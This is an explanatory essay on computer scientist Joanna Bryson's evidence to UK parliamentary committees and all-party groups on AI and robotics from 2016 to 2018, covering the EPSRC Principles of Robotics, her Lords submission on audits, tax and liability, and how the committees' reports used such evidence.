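# Joanna Bryson's evidence to the UK Parliament on AI and robotics

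## Bryson's starting point and the 2016 Commons inquiry

Joanna Bryson is a computer scientist who argues that AI systems are objects people make, and that the people who build, own and use them must answer for what those systems do. She studied behavioural science, AI and psychology before earning a doctorate in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2001. According to her curriculum vitae of July 2020, she joined the University of Bath in October 2002, founded its AI research group and stayed until January 2020. In February 2020 she became Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, a private university for public policy. Most of her dealings with the UK Parliament date from her later years at Bath. The published record does not support the common assumption that she gave evidence to a House of Commons inquiry into robotics and AI in 2016.

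### How Parliament takes evidence

Part of the confusion comes from the word "evidence", which has several meanings at Westminster. A select committee is a formal committee of the Commons or the Lords that takes evidence, publishes it and issues reports, to which the government replies. Anyone may answer a committee's call for evidence, and a document that the committee accepts becomes written evidence. For oral evidence, the committee invites a witness to answer questions in person and publishes the transcript. Written evidence on its own therefore doesn't show that the committee sought out the person who submitted it.

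An all-party parliamentary group, or APPG, is an informal group of members of both Houses with a shared interest. It can hear speakers, but it has no official standing as a committee, and the government does not have to reply to it. These groups still use some of the committees' terms. APPG AI (2017), the group on artificial intelligence that began work that January, counted seven "evidence meetings" in its findings for the year. APPG AI's *Governance, Social and Organisational Perspective for AI* (2017) records eight pieces of oral evidence and eight of written evidence for the fifth meeting. A speaker can therefore have given "oral evidence" in Parliament without appearing before a select committee. Bryson spoke to all-party groups, but she was not an oral witness before the Lords committee that took her written evidence in 2017.

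### AI as an artefact

Bryson's starting point is that every AI system is an artefact, meaning an object that people make deliberately. Somebody therefore decided what it is for, which data to train it on, how much to test it and whether to release it. When the system does harm, an investigator can trace the harm back to the people who made those decisions. The investigation cannot stop at the machine, because those decisions produced it. Bryson's later case against giving robots legal personality, the status of holding rights and duties in law, rests on the same reasoning.

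The artefact claim faces two difficulties. The first is that a learning system can do things nobody programmed it to do. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in one game after a move so odd that commentators took it for a malfunction. Its developers had not chosen that move, but they had chosen the training method and the match, and a defender of the artefact claim can say that choices of that kind make developers responsible. This seems right when a developer releases a system without proper testing, but it is less convincing when the developer tested carefully and still could not have foreseen the failure.

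The other difficulty is that an artefact usually has many makers. In 2016 AAAI, an international association of AI researchers, and UKCRC, a British expert panel on computing, put an open question to MPs: is a robot's owner liable, or its user, its designers, the standards bodies or the body that verified it? Bryson's claim rules out holding the robot itself liable, but law is needed to decide which of the others is.

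### The five Principles of Robotics

Bryson had already helped to turn the claim into rules. In 2010 two public research funders, the Arts and Humanities Research Council and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), held a joint workshop that drafted five Principles of Robotics. EPSRC published them in May 2011 under fourteen names, Bryson's among them. The principles address designers, builders and users. They are rules for people, and no robot has to understand or obey them. Alan Winfield, in *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, his 2016 evidence to the Commons, gave a short version of all five:

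1. Robots are multi-use tools. Designers should not build one solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security. The exception is a wide one, since armed forces are the obvious customers for such a machine.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents. Designers and operators should see to it that robots comply with existing law and with fundamental rights, including privacy, "as far as is practicable". An owner cannot plead that the robot decided.
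3. Robots are products. Designers should work by processes that assure safety and security, which puts a robot maker in much the same position as the maker of a car or a kettle.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and the robot's machine nature should be transparent. A companion robot that lets a lonely owner believe it is fond of her would be a plain breach.
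5. "The person with legal responsibility for a robot should be attributed." It must be possible to find out who answers for a given machine, as a number plate makes it possible to find a car's keeper.

The rule on attribution solves only part of the many-makers problem, because it requires that someone be named but leaves the law to decide who. The principles are also only guidance, with no regulator behind them, and they concern robots. Winfield, one of the fourteen, told MPs that most work on ethics and regulation had dealt with robotics because physical machines are easier to define and regulate, and that software AI now needed more urgent attention. A search engine or a credit-scoring program has no body to disguise, so the rule against deception covers such software only if it is read very broadly.

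### The inquiry and its evidence list

The Commons Science and Technology Committee opened its inquiry on 22 March 2016, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. It had earlier asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, which the government could not produce. The committee invited submissions on jobs and skills, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. It published its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (HC 145), on 12 October 2016.

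The committee received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses, six on 24 May 2016 and six on 28 June. The transcript of the second hearing, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), opens with witnesses from University College London, Deloitte and the University of Oxford. Bryson did not testify at either hearing.

The list of written evidence has no entry under Bryson's name or the University of Bath's either. It has 65 entries, two of which, for the funding agency Innovate UK and the education researcher Rose Luckin, cover two submissions each, bringing the total to 67. The committee's reference numbers run up to 76 with nine gaps, but the committee warned that its processing system generates the numbers and that they may not be complete. The count of 67 also rules out another accepted submission. Bryson's 2020 curriculum vitae doesn't list evidence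 to this inquiry either. She spent the 2015–16 academic year on sabbatical at Princeton, though nothing shows that this is why she is absent.

A joint submission could still include contributions from people the list does not name. The clearest example is the response from AAAI and UKCRC, which both consulted members without naming them all. Bryson was not yet a member of UKCRC, which elected her only in November 2017. AAAI's coordinator consulted what he called a representative selection of its members, but it is unknown whether she was among them. The joint response does not mention Bryson or the five principles.

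### Indirect routes into the inquiry

If Bryson did not write to the committee, her ideas may still have reached it through other people. The clearest example is Winfield's submission. He restated the five principles in his fifth paragraph and gave the full author list, including Bryson, in a reference. The committee had this document from May 2016, but that does not show that anyone used the principles. It cited Winfield twice, once on why people trust airlines and once on the need to investigate the logic of a disastrous decision, and both points come from later paragraphs of his submission. Neither "Bryson" nor "Principles of Robotics" appears in HC 145.

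MPs also heard of the principles in person. On 24 May, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the chair asked what the research councils were doing about ethics. Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK and came from EPSRC, replied that the councils held workshops on "principles of robotics", that the findings were on their website and that they were updating them. He named no authors and recited none of the principles. No text shows that any MP or clerk looked them up afterwards.

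The report also cites two more of the fourteen authors, in passages that don't mention the principles. The committee used evidence from Geoff Pegman of the firm R U Robots in discussing digital skills and the importance of European research money. It also quoted a public lecture in which Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at Sussex, called the abilities of current AI "specialised tricks".

The Royal Society is a looser connection between Bryson and the committee. She contributed to an evidence event held by its machine-learning project in January 2016. The Royal Society's *Consultation response* (2016) records that three months later the project's chair, Peter Donnelly, wrote to the committee's chair to share some insights before the hearings. Nick Jennings spoke for the project's working group in May. Bryson's points may have reached the committee through the project, but no text documents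 this. The Society's notice of the letter does not mention her, and Jennings did not cite her in the answers that the committee quoted. Her points may also have reached the committee through personal ties, but this is undocumented too. Tony Prescott of Sheffield, whose submission the committee cited several times, had examined Bryson's master's thesis in psychology and organised a workshop with her, which shows only that they knew each other.

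### What the committee concluded

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee found that AI systems were rarely set up to explain their decisions. It thought this harmless in a board game but serious in medicine or finance. A patient, for example, might reasonably want a justification from a human being. Several witnesses wanted systems whose workings people could inspect. The committee noted that a new European data protection law would create a right to an explanation of automated decisions from 2018, but that the referendum on leaving the European Union had left the law's future in Britain unclear. It made no recommendation on transparency.

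The Principles of Robotics and the committee both refer to transparency, but their concerns overlap less than the shared term suggests. The 2011 rule, which is about deception, says users should be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. The committee was concerned with explaining why a system reached one result and not another. A program can make clear that it is a program and still provide no explanation for refusing a loan.

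Bias was a newer concern. The committee described reports that Google's photo application had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. Two Nottingham researchers, Ansgar Koene and Yohko Hatada, explained that training data tend to carry the prejudices of the culture they come from. A system trained mostly on white faces will do worse on others. Dave Coplin of Microsoft added that the people who write algorithms build their own biases into them. None of the five principles mentions bias. The closest requires robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, which would implicitly include discrimination law.

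Accountability is the subject on which the committee's evidence comes closest to Bryson's views. Coplin told MPs that the people who make an algorithm must be held accountable for its outcome, which is almost exactly her position. He was a Microsoft executive speaking for himself and his company, and nothing in the record connects his remark to her. Resemblance to Bryson's views is not enough to show her influence, since several people evidently held this view in 2016.

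The committee did not settle who should pay when a machine causes harm. The Law Society had listed who might be liable for a driverless car (manufacturer, software developer, owner and so on) and warned that courts develop the law only after something has gone wrong, at some cost to those involved. After the hearings, the government proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to cover product liability and otherwise leaving the courts to apply the existing rules on defective products and negligence. This proposal fits the principles well because it treats the car as a product, relies on existing law and looks for a responsible person. But it came from the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, and the committee only reported it.

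Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 and the government disagreed about autonomous weapons. Moyes wanted a human to specify every target, while the government held that existing humanitarian law was enough. The committee recorded both positions and made no recommendation on the issue. The principles would not have helped the committee much, because they make an exception for national security.

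The committee thought it too soon for regulations covering the whole sector. Its main proposal on ethics was instead a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The Commission would examine social, ethical and legal implications, establish principles for developing and applying AI, and advise the government on any limits that needed regulation. Its members would include lawyers, social scientists, philosophers and engineers, with places for industry, charities and the public. The committee credited the idea to a joint submission from research groups including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and to a similar scheme from the innovation charity Nesta. The research groups had in mind Mary Warnock's inquiry into IVF in the 1980s. Winfield had also asked for such a group, perhaps a Royal Commission.

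The committee's request for principles is odd, because EPSRC had published five in 2011, Winfield had written them out for the committee and Nelson had told it where to find them. When the committee surveyed existing ethical initiatives, it listed DeepMind's ethics board, a programme at the engineers' institute IEEE and work in the European Parliament, but left out EPSRC's principles, the one initiative sponsored by a British public body. It gave no reason. It may have thought rules for robots too narrow for AI in general, which would have been a fair objection, or it may have overlooked them among 67 submissions. The report gives no grounds for counting the principles among its sources.

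### The government's reply

The Royal Society (2016) responded to the committee's report on the day of publication by pointing to a review of data governance that it was already running with the British Academy. On 21 October, the Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposed Commission. On 30 November, in a letter about a separate report on robotics and AI (10 Downing Street, 2016), the Prime Minister described the committee's work as a case for a government strategy and for better science and engineering skills. That description is fair to the chapters on industry but leaves out the ethical questions.

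The formal reply followed on 16 January 2017. The next day, Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, the co-chairs of the data governance review, welcomed the government's signal that it would draw on expertise to establish principles and regulation for AI and machine learning (Royal Society, 2017). They had an interest in reading the reply this way, since their own review was an obvious source of that expertise for ministers. Their statement does not mention the standing Commission. They too described the principles as still to be established, more than five years after EPSRC had published the set that Bryson helped to write.

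## The 2017 written submission to the House of Lords committee

The House of Lords appointed its own Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017, five months after the government replied to the Commons report, and this time Bryson submitted evidence. The committee's thirteen members had until the end of March 2018 to report on the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. According to the call for evidence in the House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018), they put eleven questions to the public and asked for "pragmatic solutions", practical examples and each respondent's definition of AI. Submissions were due by 6 September and limited to six sides of A4.

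### Authorship and text

The committee's list of witnesses has an entry for the Department of Computer Science at the University of Bath (AIC0099), but none for Bryson by name. Her curriculum vitae links to the same document as the department's entry, number 69582, and describes it as five pages of written evidence on behalf of the department. The committee released it on 11 October 2017, the day it made 200 items of evidence public, according to AI Business' *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (2017).

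The evidence is formally the department's, but it reads as Bryson's own. She writes "I" throughout, declines to discuss consent because she lacks the expertise, and refers to her work for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy. Nothing in the text shows that her colleagues approved it. Much of it concerns tax, inequality and encryption, on which a computer science department is unlikely to have a collective view.

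Bryson published her answers on her personal blog and then on the University of Bath's policy blog, where *Tomorrow comes today* sets them out under the committee's questions. The university also supplied the piece to the news site Phys.org in January 2018, but that version, *How policymakers should approach AI* (2018), stops after the fifth answer. The Bath version differs from the text the committee received. In her last answer, Bryson refers to OECD recommendations mentioned in her introduction, but its introduction does not mention the OECD, so someone evidently replaced the original opening. The Bath version also has a new conclusion urging policymakers to act on her advice now, not in ten or twenty years.

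Bryson's answers cite one book, but she told the committee that she had separately provided the OECD recommendations, which ran to 30 pages with full references. These are probably the white paper she delivered to the OECD in May 2017, which was still under embargo in March 2019. If so, the committee could check her sources but the public could not.

### Technology, inequality and tax

Bryson began by defining AI, as the committee had asked, as "any technological artefact that generates action in response to its own perception of ...". She chose this definition partly because it includes the mechanical governors that kept steam engines at a steady speed during the industrial revolution. If AI has developed continuously since then, governments can learn from what happened each time technology increased people's capacity to compute. The definition would work poorly in law because a thermostat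 meets it, but she offered it as an aid to clear thinking about policy.

She then argued that computation is a physical process that takes time, energy and storage space, so nobody can compute everything, and no country, company or machine will suddenly become omniscient and dominate the world. This argument rules out omniscience, but a system could be dangerous without it. She also thought that within 5 to 20 years AI would quite likely be able to capture and express all the knowledge that people have passed on through culture. Large language models have since brought that much closer.

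Bryson was worried about dangers that already existed. She wrote that companies could predict individuals' behaviour better than they cared to admit, and she thought it very likely that people exploiting this ability were compromising democracy, notably in the UK. She offered no evidence in her answer for the claim about democracy. She also expected faster change to put people out of work for periods, and asked for adequate minimum wages, savings and a civil safety net to support them during those periods.

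Her other request was about encryption. She accused the government of outlawing adequate encryption and called this a severe threat to the country. She returned to encryption in her second answer, on whether the excitement about AI was justified. She said it was, and "if anything belated", because the richest companies in both China and the West already relied on AI. She also said that AI was not a legal or moral actor and would not take over the world on its own. She saw the threat as society's growing reliance on digital and electrical infrastructure that is easier to attack, and argued that backdoors in encryption would make the attacks easier still.

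The third question was how to prepare the public, and the committee suggested jobs, retraining and skills as possible topics. Bryson mainly recommended reducing the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. She gave no target for the coefficient, but argued that less inequality would protect social mobility and leave innovators free to hire others. She saw the redistribution of 1945 to 1978 as an economic response to petroleum and early information technology, and thought that newer technology required more redistribution, backed by international regulation that extended the EU's treaties.

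The committee next asked who was gaining the most from AI and who the least. Bryson named neither group. She wrote that everyone had gained immeasurably from easy access to knowledge, and that poor people now lived longer than billionaires had a century ago. She took talk of wage stagnation as a sign that prices measure economic value badly, and called for heavy investment in the social sciences. This fourth answer is hard to reconcile with her third, which describes rising inequality as a threat to political stability, though she repeated that warning at the end of the fourth.

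In her next two answers, Bryson wrote that Britain was doing an outstanding job of explaining AI to the public and should keep funding that work, with more online outreach by universities. She also wrote that AI affected every sector, so researchers should work out how to make it a standard part of software engineering, and schools should introduce software engineering before A-level.

The seventh answer, on data monopolies, contains the submission's most original economic argument. Bryson thought that data explained only part of the dominance of a few internet companies, and she attributed the rest to the low cost of delivering the results of computation. Thousands of bakeries survive because travelling to the best one costs money, but one search engine company can serve everyone at almost no such cost. She added that people give Google and Facebook information in exchange for services,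 and since no money changes hands, the state collects no tax on the exchange. She said governments could either put a monetary value on these transactions or shift from taxing income to taxing wealth, which she believed had become harder to hide. She left the committee's question about how to safeguard data mostly to later answers.

### Privacy, audit and regulation

Bryson defined ethics as the behaviours that a society uses to maintain itself, so she considered all her earlier answers relevant to the eighth question, on ethics. She added concerns about privacy and diversity, arguing that people who know enough about us can manipulate us and that human innovation has always depended on individuals being different. She saw AI as only one of the threats to that diversity. She was also concerned that detailed legislation on teaching left teachers with too little autonomy.

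The ninth question was when a lack of transparency, or "black boxing", is acceptable and when the law should forbid it. Citing Frank Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society*, Bryson argued that the opacity comes less from algorithms than from the unregulated gathering and spread of data about people, but she did not say when it should be forbidden. She proposed dedicated regulators for AI and information technology, like those for drugs and the environment. She did not want governance to be purely national, because the party in power might have benefited from an irregularity. She also argued that companies can be regulated without having to publish their code, since medicine is full of intellectual property and is still well regulated.

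Her answer to the tenth question, on the role of government, contains the most practical proposal in the submission. Citizens, or advocates acting for them, could trigger an audit of a software system if they suspected misuse of data or unfair or unlawful bias. The company would then have to show that the system's decisions carried out lawful duties, did not disadvantage people for protected characteristics such as race or sex, and were not arbitrary. Bryson listed several possible defences:

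- The company could demonstrate that its code is valid.
- It could show that the system behaves appropriately across a relevant range of inputs.
- It could identify the part of a person's profile that produced the disputed result.
- If the complaint is about data, it could show that the data came from a legitimate source.

Bryson had declined to discuss consent two answers earlier, but here she wrote that data about a person is part of that person, and that companies should use it only for purposes the person has consented to.

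To begin with, citizens would probably have to collect a threshold number of suspected cases before an audit could start. Governments and charities would run automated systems that matched related complaints and passed on explanations already given. But this matching helps only once people have complained, and someone whose loan application fails sees only one case and may not know that software made the decision. Bryson warned in the blog's introduction that the effects of AI are covert. She did not suggest a number for the threshold or any penalty for a company that failed its audit.

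The last question was about lessons from abroad, and Bryson answered that the UK should keep taking part in the EU's work on AI. *250 words of advice on AI policy to the UK* (Bryson, 2017) made a similar case that November, although the country had voted to leave. In a comment added in 2021, Bryson acknowledged that so many words on Brexit might look odd later, but recalled that the referendum had been only advisory. Britain left the EU in January 2020 and so lost the check on self-interested governments that her ninth answer had relied on.

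### From design choices to liability

The words "accountability" and "liability" do not appear in the eleven answers. The last part of Bryson's argument comes from the 250-word text, which summarises a talk she gave to the all-party group on AI in September 2017. She later called it a summary of the Lords evidence as well, but it is a loose one, since the answers contain no equivalent to its passage on liability.

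Her argument starts from the artefact claim, by which any harm can be traced back to people's decisions. For example, a bank might buy a program to score loan applications and decide them on the score alone.

Records of the decisions behind the program can include past versions of the code, notes on where the data came from and the results of tests before release. Bryson does not list in her answers which records a developer must keep, but a company without any would struggle to pass her audit. It cannot prove that its data came from a legitimate source if nobody noted the source, and its engineers cannot rerun the case if they have overwritten the version that scored the application.

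The records make it possible to find the firm whose decisions caused the harm, and Bryson wanted that firm to face "standard product liabilities" because the justice system rewards and dissuades humans, not machines. A fine, for example, gives a company a reason to change its conduct but has no such effect on a program. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an overview chapter for lawyers and regulators, Bryson (2019) argued more generally that law, regulation and diplomacy work by persuading humans to behave in ways that keep other humans secure, and that AI does not change this.

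Liability should also lead companies to keep better records. Bryson (2018) told another all-party group that the key role of governance is to maintain human accountability, which then motivates transparency and security. A bank that expects to answer for its loan decisions will want proof that it tested the program, whether or not a regulator has asked for it. The EPSRC principles had required only that someone be legally responsible for a robot. On Bryson's argument, that responsibility also gives the person a reason to keep evidence. She expected cleaner, more maintainable code as a result. She also opposed any reduction in liability for systems that companies cannot predict or maintain, because it would reward poor engineering.

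### Learned behaviour

Learned behaviour that nobody specified, like AlphaGo's odd move, is the hardest case for this argument too. Bryson had studied an example with Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan. Their paper "Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human biases", published in *Science* in April 2017, showed that a program that learns word meanings from ordinary text also learns the prejudices in the text, although no programmer put them there.

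Suppose an employer uses such a program to sift job applications, and it ranks people with certain names lower. After the 2017 paper, neither the developer nor the employer could easily claim that the bias was unforeseeable. An auditor would check whether they had tested the program on matched applications that differed only in the name. If they had not, they are clearly at fault, and Bryson's argument works well.

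Standard product liability offers limited help when careful testing misses a new kind of failure. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove negligence. But the Act covers injury and damage to private property, so the job applicant would have to turn to discrimination law. The Act also gives producers a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have let them discover the defect. The developer of a model that does something nobody could have foreseen could readily use that defence. Existing law therefore already contains some of the leniency that Bryson opposed, and keeping it unchanged would not have achieved her aims.

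Another objection is that records do not explain a learned model. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that training adjusts, and an auditor with complete records of the training data and tests still could not work out from them what any one weight means. Bryson replied that auditors do not need to know this, just as they check an accountant's work without examining the neurons in the accountant's brain. Her tenth answer relies on the same idea, that an audit concerns the system's effects.

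Bryson's comparison with accountants works well for decisions that a company makes in large numbers. An auditor can resubmit a rejected loan application with a different postcode to see whether the result changes, or compare rejection rates between groups, without examining the model's internals. The comparison is weaker for rare failures. An accountant can answer questions about the ledger, but the only records of a model's behaviour are those its engineers chose to log. If a system goes wrong once in a million runs, the developer's tests may never have produced the fault, and the records will show that the developer worked carefully but not what caused the fault. A court could still make the firm pay, which is most of what Bryson wanted, but the engineers could not be sure they had fixed the fault without knowing its cause.

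## How the Lords committee's 2018 report used the evidence

The Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* on 16 April 2018. Bryson's five pages were one of 223 pieces of written evidence, and the committee also questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Three of its conclusions bear directly on her concerns. The committee wanted a code of ethics for AI and systems that explain their decisions, and it asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, to examine liability.

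### Citations of the Bath submission

The committee's footnotes identify each piece of evidence by author and reference number. No footnote in the first 210 of the report's 420 paragraphs cites AIC0099, the University of Bath's submission, and Bryson's name does not appear there either. Those paragraphs cover intelligibility, bias and data monopolies, all of which she had written to the committee about. In the same pages, the committee cited the University of Liverpool's computer science department twice, on the public's mistaken impressions of AI and on how little people know about the use of their data. This check does not cover the later chapters on inequality, liability and the code, which may credit her evidence.

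The committee could have read Bryson's submission without citing it in a footnote. A better test of uncredited influence is whether the committee adopted an argument that few other witnesses were likely to make. Bryson made at least two such arguments. Her definition of AI was broad enough to include the governor on a steam engine. The committee instead used the government's definition, technologies that perform tasks otherwise requiring human intelligence, and added that today's systems can usually learn or adapt.

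Her other unusual argument was that the low cost of delivering the results of computation helped a few internet companies to dominate. The committee instead described a data network effect, in which users supply data, the data improve the product and the better product attracts more users. It urged the government and the competition regulator to review the monopolisation of data. Its closest remark to her argument was that anyone can copy a dataset at almost no cost, which concerns data rather than the delivery of results.

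More surprisingly, the report's pages on prejudice do not cite the 2017 *Science* paper on learned bias that Bryson co-wrote. The committee took much the same point from Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute, who said that machine learning puts the biases we call culture into a black box and fixes them there.

### The witnesses heard in person

The House of Lords' *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* includes no session with Bryson. Her blog may have encouraged the belief that she appeared before the committee, because she lists her submission there as "testimony", although she adds that it was written.

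At its first session, the committee heard from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and two computer scientists, Wendy Hall of Southampton and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. Alan Winfield, who co-wrote the EPSRC principles with Bryson, appeared in the third session with Konstantinos Karachalios of the engineers' standards body IEEE-SA. Lilian Edwards, a lawyer and another of the principles' fourteen co-authors, sent written evidence. The committee therefore had access to people who shared much of Bryson's outlook, even if no one read her submission.

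The committee cited Winfield's oral evidence for the point that access to a system's source code will not necessarily reveal why the system made a particular decision. This is close to Bryson's position, since she had argued that governments could regulate companies without making them publish their code, but the footnote credits Winfield.

Bostrom's view of AI was much further from hers. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. In the first 210 paragraphs of its report, the committee cited his oral evidence only once, for the point that no AI system yet had common sense. It also cited his institute's written evidence, which warned that high salaries in industry made it hard for universities and government to recruit AI experts.

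On long-term risk, the committee's view was much closer to Bryson's. It said it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real risks and opportunities were "far more mundane". Several witnesses had complained that talk of superintelligence distracted people from immediate problems, and the committee cited John Naughton and Toby Walsh for this point. It also cited Wooldridge in stating that there had been little or no progress towards artificial general intelligence (a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities), a judgement that large language models made out of date within a few years.

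### The AI code

The committee asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a new government advisory body, to draw up a cross-sector code "with a degree of urgency". Public bodies and companies that developed or used AI would sign up to it, and it would ask them to consider setting up ethical advisory boards. In time it could become the basis for legislation. The committee offered five principles as a starting point:

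1. Developers should create AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness.
3. Nobody should use AI to diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
4. All citizens have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
5. Nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

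Bryson had proposed dedicated regulators for AI and information technology, and audits that citizens could trigger, but not a code. The committee disagreed about regulators, without mentioning her. It thought that blanket regulation of AI was inappropriate "at this stage" and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors, provided they had the money.

One likely source for this view is the Royal Society's April 2017 report on machine learning, which favoured regulation sector by sector. The committee named it among the reports it had tried to build on. Bryson has a documented connection to the report, because she contributed to an evidence event for the same Royal Society project, but the report favoured a different approach to regulators from the one she asked for.

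The committee's principles overlap with EPSRC's in opposing deception and limiting the use of machines to harm people. The committee's limit on harm lacks EPSRC's exception for national security, but it applies only to "autonomous" power, so a weapon that waits for a human order would comply.

The larger difference is that none of the committee's five principles covers who is responsible when an AI system harms someone. Two of EPSRC's principles deal with responsibility, which was the centre of Bryson's argument. The committee also noted that many organisations were already writing their own codes, so it could have proposed one without drawing on EPSRC's. The overlap between the two is therefore weak evidence of influence.

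### Intelligibility

The committee used "intelligibility" to cover two approaches. Technical transparency means experts can see how a system works, for example by reading its code. Explainability means developers build the system so that it can give the information and logic behind its decisions. The committee thought full technical transparency difficult, perhaps impossible, for some kinds of AI. It still wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if these were less powerful or accurate.

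In most other cases the committee preferred explanations. It thought it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Developers might therefore have to delay some uses of deep neural networks, which could not yet generate such explanations.

The committee's standard is stricter than what Bryson wanted. In an audit, she would have accepted test results that don't explain any individual decision. A bank whose neural network had passed thousands of matched tests might therefore pass her audit but fail to meet the committee's standard.

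Other witnesses had put arguments like hers to the committee:

- Seven researchers from Edinburgh proposed licensing critical systems that passed standardised tests, whatever mechanism they used.
- Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia said that engineers could break a complex system into pieces and test whether it did what they expected.
- Several submissions called it unrealistic to expect more of AI than of human decision-makers, who can be just as hard to understand. Bryson's comparison with accountants makes a similar point.

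The committee described these views and then adopted the more demanding rule. It therefore considered and largely rejected a position close to Bryson's, but attributed it to other people.

The committee's rule clearly helps someone whose loan application fails, because that person wants a reason rather than a test certificate. But a system can produce a convincing explanation that does not describe how it reached the decision, and an auditor can check results more easily than explanations. Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law, suggested a compromise that would require transparency where a system put fundamental rights at risk and tolerate less of it elsewhere if the benefits to society were large and the people who lost out could be compensated. Such a scheme would depend heavily on liability law, which Bryson also relied on.

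The committee recommended auditing, but mainly of data. It wanted public money to support tools for testing whether training datasets represented the population and whether systems trained on them were likely to make prejudiced decisions. Industry would use these tools voluntarily at first. The recommendation omitted the most distinctive part of Bryson's proposal, which was to give citizens the power to demand an audit.

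### Liability and the Law Commission

The committee found no consensus on whether existing law was adequate when an AI system malfunctioned, underperformed or made a harmful mistake. It was particularly concerned about algorithms that learn and change on their own. It asked the Law Commission to clarify the law and, at the very least, to establish clear principles of accountability and intelligibility.

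Bryson's submission does not mention liability, so it is an unlikely source for this recommendation. She had set out her views on liability in a talk to the all-party group on AI in September 2017. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the select committee, declared that he also co-chaired the all-party group, and the Bishop of Oxford, another committee member, was its treasurer. Either could have heard the talk or read a summary of it, but no document connects it to the recommendation.

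The recommendation also differs from Bryson's view that standard product liability should apply, because the committee left open whether the existing rules were adequate. It had reason to do so, since the Consumer Protection Act includes a defence for undiscoverable defects. Disagreement among the witnesses is enough to explain why the committee wanted lawyers to look at the matter.

### What became of the conclusions

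The government replied in June 2018, and the Lords debated the report on 19 November. Lord Clement-Jones opened the debate and praised the committee's "high degree of unanimity", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018). The debate was on a motion to take note of the report, which did not commit ministers to any action.

The Law Commission began a review of automated vehicles in March 2018, a month before the Lords report. That work led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires an identifiable organisation to answer for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. This is the kind of attribution Bryson had wanted, but it covers only road vehicles. The Law Commission did not publish a general discussion paper on AI and the law until July 2025, seven years after the committee asked for clarity. In it, the Commission proposed no reforms but raised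 the possibility of granting some AI systems legal personality, which Bryson had long opposed. The Commission also took on a review of product liability that year.

The committee had wanted official guidance on intelligibility, and in 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance on explaining decisions made with AI. The proposed ban on unexplained systems did not become law, and companies have since put large neural networks into very wide use without meeting the committee's standard. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also gave organisations more freedom to make significant decisions by software alone, although people still have the right to contest these decisions and ask for human intervention.

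The cross-sector code did not appear either. A follow-up report, *No Room for Complacency*, came out in December 2020 and recommended that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation set national standards for the ethical development and use of AI. The Lords did not debate it until 25 May 2022 (Hansard, 2022). By late 2023 the government had disbanded both the AI Council, which was meant to help with the code, and the Centre's advisory board. That autumn, Wendy Hall told a Lords committee, "I cannot tell you if there is a functioning AI strategy" (Computer Weekly, *Experts call for government to look beyond AI safety*).

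In March 2023 the government published a white paper with five cross-sector principles of its own. They include explainability, a means of redress, and accountability, which the Lords committee's 2018 list had left out. Existing regulators were to apply the principles without a new statute, much as the committee had recommended.

At least one member of that committee has since concluded that this is not enough. Lord Holmes of Richmond had endorsed the 2018 finding that blanket AI regulation was inappropriate at that stage. Hansard (2026) records that on 4 June 2026 he told the Lords that the country needed a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill now".

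## Testimony to all-party groups on robot rights and future risk

Bryson's talks in Parliament were to all-party groups. Her curriculum vitae (Bryson, 2025) lists four sessions: on the governance of AI in September 2017, on its long-term risks in July 2018, on the rights of robots in December 2021 and on intellectual property in January 2022. She went much further on existential risk and legal personality for machines in these talks than in her Lords evidence.

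### Governance, September 2017

At the first session, on 11 September 2017, Bryson spoke to the all-party group on AI in Committee Room 4A of the House of Lords. Speaking in that room did not make her talk evidence to the Lords select committee, whose deadline for written evidence had passed five days earlier and which did not question its first witness until October. People understandably mistook it for such evidence because Lord Clement-Jones chaired both the committee and this meeting.

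Bryson was one of eight speakers. According to APPG AI, she warned against over-personifying machines and said that many of the ethical problems people now associate with AI are centuries old. Bias was her main example. She thought developers could write explicit instructions to filter out the prejudices that systems pick up from people, although such instructions only work for prejudices somebody has thought to look for.

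She asked the government to enable both routine and on-demand audits of algorithms. Her Lords submission had relied on citizens to complain, but routine audits could catch unfair treatment that its victims never notice.

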